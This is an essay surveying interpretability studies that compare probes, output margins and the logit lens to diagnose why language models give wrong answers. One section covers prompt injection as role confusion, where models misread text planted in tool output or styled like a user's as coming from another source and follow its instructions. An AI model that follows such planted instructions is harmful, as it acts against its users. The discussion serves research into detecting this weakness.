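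*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to mean that the states encode the property. That seems too strong, because a probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a shortcut that generalises. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to contain the word "bomb", a probe can learn to detect "bomb", and a control with random labels won't reveal this. To find such shortcuts, researchers need a classifier trained on the text alone and test items whose wording suggests the wrong label, such as harmless requests that contain "bomb".

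Choo and colleagues used probes to predict the answers to three yes/no questions about a query: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it asks for a change in the outside world, such as a booking. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. They compared the probes with three text-only classifiers and with the models' own answers when prompted with written definitions and four examples. They also used queries that contained a misleading cue. One gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for that number, so the title suggests live data that the question doesn't need.

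| All three answers right | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| The models' own answers | 54.4–69.5% | – |

Most of the probes' performance on ordinary queries could evidently be achieved from the words alone. Their lead on misleading queries is better evidence that the states contain something more abstract, though their performance also dropped by more than 30 points on those queries.

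The models' own answers are much less accurate than the probes, and Choo and colleagues describe the information as "structured but silent". For Llama 3.1 8B, only the probes got all three labels right on 29.6% of queries, and only the model's answers did so on 3.6%. But the probes had learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the model had been shown four. Some of the rules are fairly arbitrary. "Find a hotel" counts as asking for no change, even if the user obviously means to book one. On the question about changes in the outside world, where an explicit rule about verbs settles most cases, Llama's answers were almost as accurate as the probe's (98.0% against 99.2%). On whether a query needs outside information, the gap was 18.5 points. The model's answers may be worse partly because nobody had taught it where the experimenters draw that line.

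### The search for latent knowledge

Probes trained on labels also learn any human mistakes in those labels, which matters most when people can't tell whether a model's answer is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid using labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

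They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model processes both texts, and the researchers record a state for each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then assigns p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, as the probability that each is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

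[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It would also be zero if the probe answered 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while for two probabilities of 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

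On ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one label, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The most suggestive test began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model still seemed to represent the right answers while its output imitated the wrong ones. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

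Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe gets zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A real probe may not be able to express every such property, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find, since that depends on what is prominent in the states. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the trace of "Yes" and "No", and then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference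 is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes often detect something other than the intended property. They used prompts asking whether a film review was positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. With Chinchilla-70B, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance, and many of the trained probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of the review, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. An instruction-trained model showed a similar effect, but Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was about as clear.

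When an unsupervised probe disagrees with a model's output, the probe may have picked up what somebody in the text believes. In that case, the disagreement isn't evidence that the model had the right answer internally but failed to output it. The reviews' sentiment was still detectable in the model's internal states, so the fault was in the method used to search for it. Labels avoid much of this problem by specifying what to look for, but they rely on what people already know.

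Orgad and colleagues trained probes on labeled data and used them both to predict errors and to choose between answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and kept the one the probe scored highest. In some cases, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions that the model mostly got wrong or where it varied between one right and one wrong answer. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still generate a wrong one.

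The probe reads each answer after the model has written it, so the experiment shows only that the model's states then distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Recognising "Hartford" is easier than coming up with it. A diagnosis of readout failure depends on whether the right answer was present when the model produced the wrong one, and sampling doesn't settle that.

The probes also worked poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually stayed above chance but rarely beat a simple score computed from the model's own output probabilities. Probes did better between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have separate signals of correctness for different skills and no general one. A developer therefore can't assume that a correctness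 probe trained on trivia will work for a different skill, such as judging whether a film review is positive. However, Orgad and colleagues also saw some transfer from trivia to maths that they could not explain.

### Sorting errors by comparing probe and output

More recent studies run a probe and the model on the same items and sort the errors by which of the two was right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did this for planning problems, in which actions change the state of a small formal world. They asked Qwen3.5 models whether a candidate answer was valid and trained a linear probe to predict its validity from the hidden states. The probe was right on 66% of samples and the models on 50%.

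| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | about 34% | 32.0% |
| Probe wrong | about 16% | 18.0% |

Huang and colleagues call the upper right cell "externalization failure", which corresponds to readout failure, and the lower right cell "latent absent". On that reading, nearly two thirds of the errors happened after the model had worked out the right judgement.

The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the probe is right on 66% of samples, the output is right on 50%, and the two are independent, the probe will be right and the output wrong on 33% of samples, which is almost exactly the observed share. Some of the probe's correct predictions must also be due to chance, since a random choice between two options is right half the time. Suppose the probe detects a real signal on a share k of the samples and performs at chance on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66,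 so k is 0.32, and about half of its correct predictions are right by chance. The count of readout failures would then shrink, perhaps by half.

The results for separate tasks are more informative than the average. On the task of working out what is true after an action, the probe was right 88% of the time, and the upper right cell held 45.0% of the samples. By the same calculation, only about one in seven of those probe successes would be luck, so the case for a readout failure is fairly strong. Two other tasks require considering everything that could ever happen, either to find which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan or to decide whether an action could ever become possible. On these, the probe was right about 58% of the time, which is close to guessing, yet the "externalization" cell still held around 30% of samples. Most of those are probably chance agreements between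 the probe and the truth.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the models largely lack an ability these harder tasks need, which is listing the states that a problem allows. To test this, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and verified list, which raised its accuracy at finding facts that can or cannot become true from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem or enumerated its states incorrectly. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a list altered to support a wrong answer reduced accuracy. This points to a computation failure at the step of listing the states, but only for that one task. The full list did not help the model find facts that every plan must pass through (53.8% without it and 52.3% with it), and it raised accuracy on the question about actions only from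 6.9% to 10.0%.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show larger gaps. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked three of them yes/no questions about charts, page layouts, pictures of words and simple shapes. They trained probes at every layer and compared the best one with the model's replies. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL 32B were:

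| Task | Best probe | Model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Reading a word | 79.8% | 54.4% |
| Parts of a page | 92.9% | 66.5% |
| Comparing items in a chart | 70.5% | 63.3% |

The best probes generally read the last token of the prompt. Probes on the image tokens stayed near 50%, but the image came before the question, so the states at those positions could not depend on what was asked. Kawasaki and colleagues also averaged the states over the whole image, which could easily obscure a small detail. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to encode the image.

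The choice of test items probably inflates the gap. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only items that a smaller Qwen model had answered wrongly, which removed 78% of the original items. This favors questions that Qwen models tend to answer wrongly. It may also give the probe a shortcut. If the smaller model was asked the same yes/no question, the correct label is always the opposite of its answer, so a probe with up to 100,000 training examples could learn to predict a typical mistake and reverse it. Still, the gap also appears in Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT, so the selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

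Retraining parts of the Qwen model tested the diagnosis more directly. On colours and shapes, retraining only the middle layers raised the accuracy of the replies from 68.0% to 93.2%, about what the probe had achieved on the original model. Retraining only the upper layers left it at 68.6%. If the answer had been ready by the middle of the network and later layers had failed to output it, retraining the upper layers should have fixed the problem. Perhaps the upper layers were trained too gently, or perhaps they can't readily learn to use an answer in the form that a linear probe can read. Either way, the location of a decodable answer was a poor guide to where the readout had failed.

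*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares probes at different token positions, whereas the studies above compare a probe with a reply. The models judged short texts, for instance whether a sentence is grammatical or fits common knowledge. One set of probes read the model's states at the tokens of the text being judged, and another read them at the tokens of its answer. The researchers placed the instruction before the text, placed it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples.

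Probe accuracy varied across these layouts by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the input text and by up to ±2.2 at the answer. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and reply accuracy was −0.15 at the input and 0.62 at the answer. Waldis and colleagues infer that instructions mostly affect how a model uses information it has already encoded. A model that gives different answers to differently worded instructions would then have encoded the text correctly and have a problem near the output. They recommend more training when information is missing at the input, and less resource-intensive changes at generation time, such as recalibration or steering, when information is present but unexpressed.

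Some of that correlation is probably built in. The states at the answer tokens can carry the "yes" or "no" that the model has just produced, so a probe there will almost inevitably track the model's behaviour. Their intervention helps with this. Blocking attention from the instruction to everything after it reduced reply accuracy by 58 points, but probe accuracy by only 0.8 points at the input and 3.0 at the answer. Blocking attention from the instruction to the input text alone reduced reply accuracy by 4 points. This fits the claim that the input's encoding doesn't depend much on the instruction. But the models had averaged 66% before the blocking, so the first block left them at around 8%, far below the 50% that random yes/no answers would score. They must mostly have stopped answering "yes" or "no" at all. The large drop therefore shows that a model needs the instruction to produce the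 right kind of answer, but it is weaker evidence about why a model that does answer gets the judgement wrong.

### Role probes: when the model misidentifies who is speaking

The planning and document studies suggest that a model's internal states often contain the needed information even when its output is wrong. One exception concerns the source of a text. Chat software tags each stretch of text with its role: system instructions, the user's message, the output of a tool such as a web search, the model's own reasoning, or its reply. The role determines how much authority the text should have. For example, a model should use a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. If a model treats text from one source as if it came from another, the reply doesn't show whether the model misidentified the source or identified it correctly and disregarded it.

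Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to detect which kind of role tag a piece of text was in from the model's internal states. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training such a probe because text tagged as the user's also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn either cue. They instead put passages of neutral web text in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. The words were identical in every class, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

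Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. This showed that the probe transferred well to dialogue, though it was trained only on web text. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they tagged the entire conversation as the user's, it scored 85%, and the probability that it was user text was only 2%. The model's internal signal for its own reasoning therefore followed the style of the text rather than the tag. Other models showed the same pattern when text in a user's style was tagged as tool output.

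This is an encoding failure as defined here, because the later layers receive wrong information about where the text came from. Training the model to follow rules about sources more strictly wouldn't help much if it applies those rules to the wrong source. The states may still contain information about the tag, however. The probe has to divide 100% among five roles, so a strong signal from style leaves little for the other roles. The tags clearly leave some trace, since the probe learned to tell the neutral passages apart. A second probe, trained on reasoning-style text under different tags, could test whether that trace remains when style and tag conflict.

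In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey tested the idea on two newer models with stricter controls. For each model, they collected 2,000 prompts in which outside text contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. They compared these with 1,000 harmless prompts built on the same template, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the layout. Such controls matter because, as they note, earlier work had traced one detector's near-perfect AUC to possible shortcuts such as text length and position. Their version of the role probe, which measured how much the outside text resembled system instructions, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.707 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.770 for Gemma-4-26B. Both are well above chance but far from reliable.

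The separation was better for prompts where the model followed the planted instruction (0.822 and 0.802) than for those where it didn't (0.631 and 0.757), as we would expect if misidentifying the source contributes to the error. But this test adapted Ye and colleagues' work rather than replicating it, since they had measured resemblance to users' text and to reasoning. Gupta and Tembey also warn that the successful prompts may differ from the rest in wording, length or source, and any of these differences could produce the same ordering.

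## Comparing internal states with the model's own output scores

A model's final logits may rank right answers above wrong ones even when the chosen token is always the same. Anyone who can read the logits could then recover the answer without using the internal states, so a probe that is more accurate than the model's replies doesn't show that the right answer was hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) set out to measure how much supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the logits.

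### A model that always answers yes

The models received logic problems that require a one-word answer, YES or NO. Each prompt lists some premises and a candidate conclusion, then asks whether the conclusion follows. The 600 problems cover 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subject areas. Every problem appears twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change of meaning. Most foils turn a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. Some keep the same words but swap who does what.

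The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50% and its replies carried no information about the logic. A linear probe on its internal states separated true conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, then repeated this with each structure held out in turn, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising a structure.

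They then looked at the output margin, here the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The margin needs no training, and it ranked true conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe could detect had evidently reached the output scores. The model still said YES every time because all 1,200 margins were positive. A model that has to choose between YES and NO picks YES whenever the margin is above zero, so zero is its decision threshold. The threshold offset measures how far the margins as a group lie from that point:

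threshold offset = average margin ÷ standard deviation of the margins

For Qwen3-0.6B it was +4.6. True conclusions mostly had larger margins than foils, but both were far on the YES side.

Some of the signal reflects how plausible the conclusion sounds, not whether it follows from the premises. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, compared with 0.962 with them included, probably because a negated conclusion often sounds odd on its own. When the foil only swapped who does what, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so for those items at least, the states reflect whether the conclusion follows.

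### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model must choose between two tokens, the path from its last internal state to its answer has two steps. The first computes the margin,

m = u · h

where h is the final vector, after rescaling, and u is the unembedding column for YES minus the column for NO. The second step gives YES if m is above zero and NO otherwise. So thousands of numbers become one number, and that number becomes a yes or a no. Neither step can add information about the logic, but either can lose it.

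If the answers are useless, there are then three possibilities. In *miscalibration*, the margin still ranks true conclusions above foils, but the threshold is in the wrong place. In *concealment*, a probe can read the verdict from the states but the margin misses it, because u points in the wrong direction. In *absence*, even a probe finds little. Some invented numbers for three true conclusions and three foils show the difference:

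| | Margins, true | Margins, foils | Probe scores, true | Probe scores, foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Concealment | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Absence | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES six times in each row. In the first row, the true conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine true-false pairs, which is an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes five of the six answers right. In the second row, any threshold on the margin leaves three answers wrong, but a threshold of 0.5 on the probe scores gets all six right. In the third row, no threshold on either the margin or the probe scores helps.

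Miscalibration and concealment are both readout failures, but only miscalibration can be fixed from outside the network. If a probe doesn't find the information in the internal states, the cause could be an encoding failure, a computation failure or a probe that missed it. Comparing internal states with output scores doesn't tell us which.

### Repairing the answers with one number

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic problems is mostly miscalibration, though a small part is concealed (the 0.076 gap between the two AUCs). If that is right, a better threshold should correct most of the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, with the threshold at about 2.93. If the margins of true conclusions and foils follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of about 80%,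 so this result is close to the best any threshold could achieve. The probe reached 89.8%.

Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled examples. But it relies on knowing that exactly half the conclusions are true, which a developer will seldom know about real questions. An older method, which estimates a model's bias from prompts with a placeholder instead of content, reached only 55.9%.

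Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). The examples mostly stopped the model from answering YES to everything and don't seem to have improved its logic much, although they also reordered the margins somewhat (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.79). Letting the model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90.2%. A new threshold on the original margins couldn't have done that, so the written reasoning probably added some computation.

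The offset also depends on the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this is arithmetic, since a large enough offset forces accuracy down to 50% whatever the model has computed. The margin's AUC is more informative. Within each model, it varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Rewording the question therefore mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the underlying judgement, much as harm scores shifted between languages in Aziz and colleagues' study of refusals. However, the corrected threshold has to be fitted to the wording, since a threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on phrasings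 whose offset differed by two standard deviations.

Training on human preferences cannot be the only cause of the offset toward agreement, because the base 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6 before that training. The base 4B model had almost none, so the offset may be a weakness of very small models. The largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks are synthetic and in English, so the balance between miscalibration and concealment could be quite different in a large model answering real questions.

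The experiments also don't show where the offset comes from. Villuri and colleagues corrected the margin after the model had computed it and never changed the offset inside the network. In Boman's terms, the error rate is sensitive at the decision stage, but that doesn't mean the fault arose there.

### Failures that a new threshold doesn't fix

A false sentence can sound false, so another task removes that clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and each candidate answer gives a final position. Every wrong candidate is the correct endpoint of some other path, so the coordinates alone can't be used to identify it as wrong. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

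Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the comparison correctly indicated that the knowledge was absent. A method that found hidden knowledge everywhere would be useless for diagnosis. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues present this as a small version of the logic result, but it looks more like concealment, because the margin is not far above chance and the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic problems. Their general conclusion, that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits, fits this case less well than it fits the 1.7B model, whose margin reached 0.799 on the maze and whose accuracy rose from 52.5% to 70.9% with a new threshold.

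The other 30 prompt combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so foils nearly always scored higher than true conclusions. The margin still separated the two, since reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.97, but no threshold can correct a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about 50% after calibration.

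Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, offer a plausible explanation. They probed two models on questions with four lettered options. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose, but it could predict the letter only later, shortly before the model answered. When they shuffled the letters and kept the options in place, the early states still predicted the option but no longer its letter. A model that works in these two stages could reach the right verdict and then attach it to the wrong letter. That would also be a readout failure, but it would happen before the threshold has any effect.

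The 8B model had yet another problem:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In free text, the 8B model did worse than the 4B one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Among the rest, 93.7% were right. A forced choice with the threshold left at zero gives 94.3%, slightly above the 94.2% that Villuri and colleagues attribute to calibration. The whole gain therefore came from comparing two logits instead of reading the written reply, and the fitted threshold contributed nothing here.

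In the two larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01. The probe still has some value, because it was right on 52 of the 82 trials that the 4B model answered wrongly. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model answered correctly.

### Facts that a model recognises but doesn't produce

A well-known study of factual questions found a much larger gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on who made a product, wrote a book, released a musician's records or married a given person. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it hadn't come up, and tested how well different scores ranked the candidates. Their measure of knowledge for one question is

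K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

They call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities. One external score is the probability of generating the answer, and another is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear probe. Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

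| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Averaged over all models and question types, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

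Miscalibration in Villuri and colleagues' sense can't explain this gap. K depends only on how the answers to one question are ordered, so no single threshold would raise it. The probe also can't just be measuring how likely the model is to say something, because the answer it ranked highest was often one the model had almost no chance of generating.

However, the probe had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores were used without training. Gekhman and colleagues also showed only that one internal score beat the external scores they tried, whereas their definition of hidden knowledge requires it to beat every possible external score. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

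Whether a model can recall a fact appears to depend heavily on the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) likewise found that reasoning brings out facts that models are otherwise practically unable to recall, even when the question has only one step.

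Calderon and colleagues suggest that some "hidden knowledge" may be knowledge that the right context would bring out. If so, the Volvo error may be a failure of retrieval, which is part of the computation, rather than of readout. When the model reads "Volvo Buses" as a candidate answer, the name may help it retrieve the fact, and the probe would then detect something that wasn't in the states when the model wrote "BMW".

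### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because the model sees all the candidates before it answers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same internal states. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option that the model will pick. The knowledge-prediction gap is the disagreement between what the first probe reads and what the model answers. It varies widely from one benchmark to another:

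| | Llama 3.1 8B, own answers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU STEM (science and maths) | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 32.6% | 36.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | 89.1% |

A simple preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the large gaps, because Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that gave the most balanced spread of answers. But a model can also favour a kind of answer wherever it appears. On about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is "undetermined" because the text doesn't contain the answer. Across two versions of the test, Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe had learned from thousands of labelled examples how often "undetermined" is right. Adding a constant to that option's score might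 have closed part of the gap, in the same way as Villuri and colleagues' threshold, but Park and colleagues don't report testing this.

A repair called KAPPA makes the smallest change to the state, at some middle or late layers, that brings the prediction probe's scores into line with the knowledge probe's scores, which are multiplied by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, nearly as high as the knowledge probe's. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe reached 80.1%. When Qwen had to answer the same questions in free text, its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

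The gains show that later layers respond when the state changes along the prediction probe's directions. They are weaker evidence that the model already had the answer, since KAPPA feeds in the output of a probe trained on the correct labels. The small gain in free text suggests that much of the repair is specific to choosing between listed options.

### Why the results disagree

The designs differ first in the model's task. *Inside-Out* includes both recalling a name and judging a given conclusion. In every setting, asking the model whether an answer was correct ranked the candidates better than the probability of generating it did. Gekhman and colleagues attribute Llama's small gap between internal and external scores to how well it judged answers when asked. So the gap shrinks when the external score comes from verification, the only task Villuri and colleagues used for their main result.

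Factual knowledge may also be more specific to each model than reasoning is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states or another model's states for the same question. Overall, both sets of states predicted correctness about equally well. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states had an advantage of roughly 5% for facts and none for maths. A probe that predicts success in maths may mostly be detecting how hard the question is.

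Another difficulty with open-ended answers is that the text alone may reveal whether they are correct. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves. For the 4B model, ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The wrong answers were mostly fragments, which can be spotted without internal access. This is a serious objection to probe studies of long replies, but it has less force against *Inside-Out*, where the candidates are short names that answer the same question. The risk there is that the probe detects familiarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, so a false answer based on a strong association produces signals much like those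 of a true one.

A forced choice doesn't remove visible clues either. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied models that decide which of two answers is better, using a benchmark where the worse answer looks more polished. The verdicts of 50 such judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while probes on the judges' internal states agreed 84.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. So the probes do detect a signal beyond length, but their adjusted accuracy is only a little more than half as far above chance as the original 84.6%.

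Across eight benchmarks, the probes' gain over the judge's verdicts closely tracked how well length alone predicted the right choice (a rank correlation of 0.90). On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time, the probes had no consistent advantage. On the two benchmarks with the strongest surface clues, the probe stayed at least 17 points ahead even when prompts told the judge to ignore length and position. On two benchmarks without such clues, the probe and simpler fixes did about equally well.

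## The logit lens: when a wrong answer appears in the layers

Comparing a probe with the model's final scores can show that a right answer was lost, but not at which layer the wrong one took over. The logit lens is the usual tool for finding that layer. It turns the model's state after any layer into scores for output tokens. Bafna and colleagues used it to separate translations that failed at comprehension from those that failed in the last layers.

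### How the lens works

Let h be the residual stream's vector at the last position after some layer, W the unembedding matrix, and "normalise" the rescaling just before it. The model's real output is then:

final logits = normalise(h + everything the later layers add) × W

The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

lens logits = normalise(h) × W

Applied after a given layer, the logit lens gives the scores the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens matches the real output. The lens needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task from labelled examples.

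Suppose the right answer has scores of 2, 4 and 4 after three successive layers, and a wrong answer has scores of 1, 2 and 7. The lens shows the right answer after the first two layers and the wrong one after the third, so the output went wrong at the third layer. That layer raised the wrong answer's score and left the right answer's score unchanged. Papers often use "suppression" both for this and for a drop in the right answer's score, although the two may need different repairs.

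The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the lens works less well on some other models. On a sample text, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token. The lens also favours some tokens whatever the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

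Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. Later layers may add much the same vector to every text, and the lens leaves that constant out. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions, so that a matrix made for the last layer misreads an earlier one. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens logits = normalise(Ah + b) × W

Each layer has its own matrix A, which converts its directions into those of the last layer, and its own vector b, which replaces the missing constant. Training adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The trained lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts the final output better at every layer.

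A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a drawback for locating an error. Suppose a model always answers "8" when given a long list of repeated words. The state at layer 5 may represent only that the list is repetitive, but a tuned lens could learn that such states lead to "8" and show "8" at layer 5, long before the model has produced it. Most studies of wrong answers therefore still use the plain logit lens, despite its faults.

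### Answers that turn wrong in late layers

In an early use of the lens on errors, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023, *Overthinking the Truth*) gave models a few solved examples before each question, with either right or wrong answers, and read off a prediction at every layer. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with wrong examples kept falling. They call this overthinking, and traced part of it to attention heads in late layers that copy the false answers from the examples. Ablating those heads reduced the effect.

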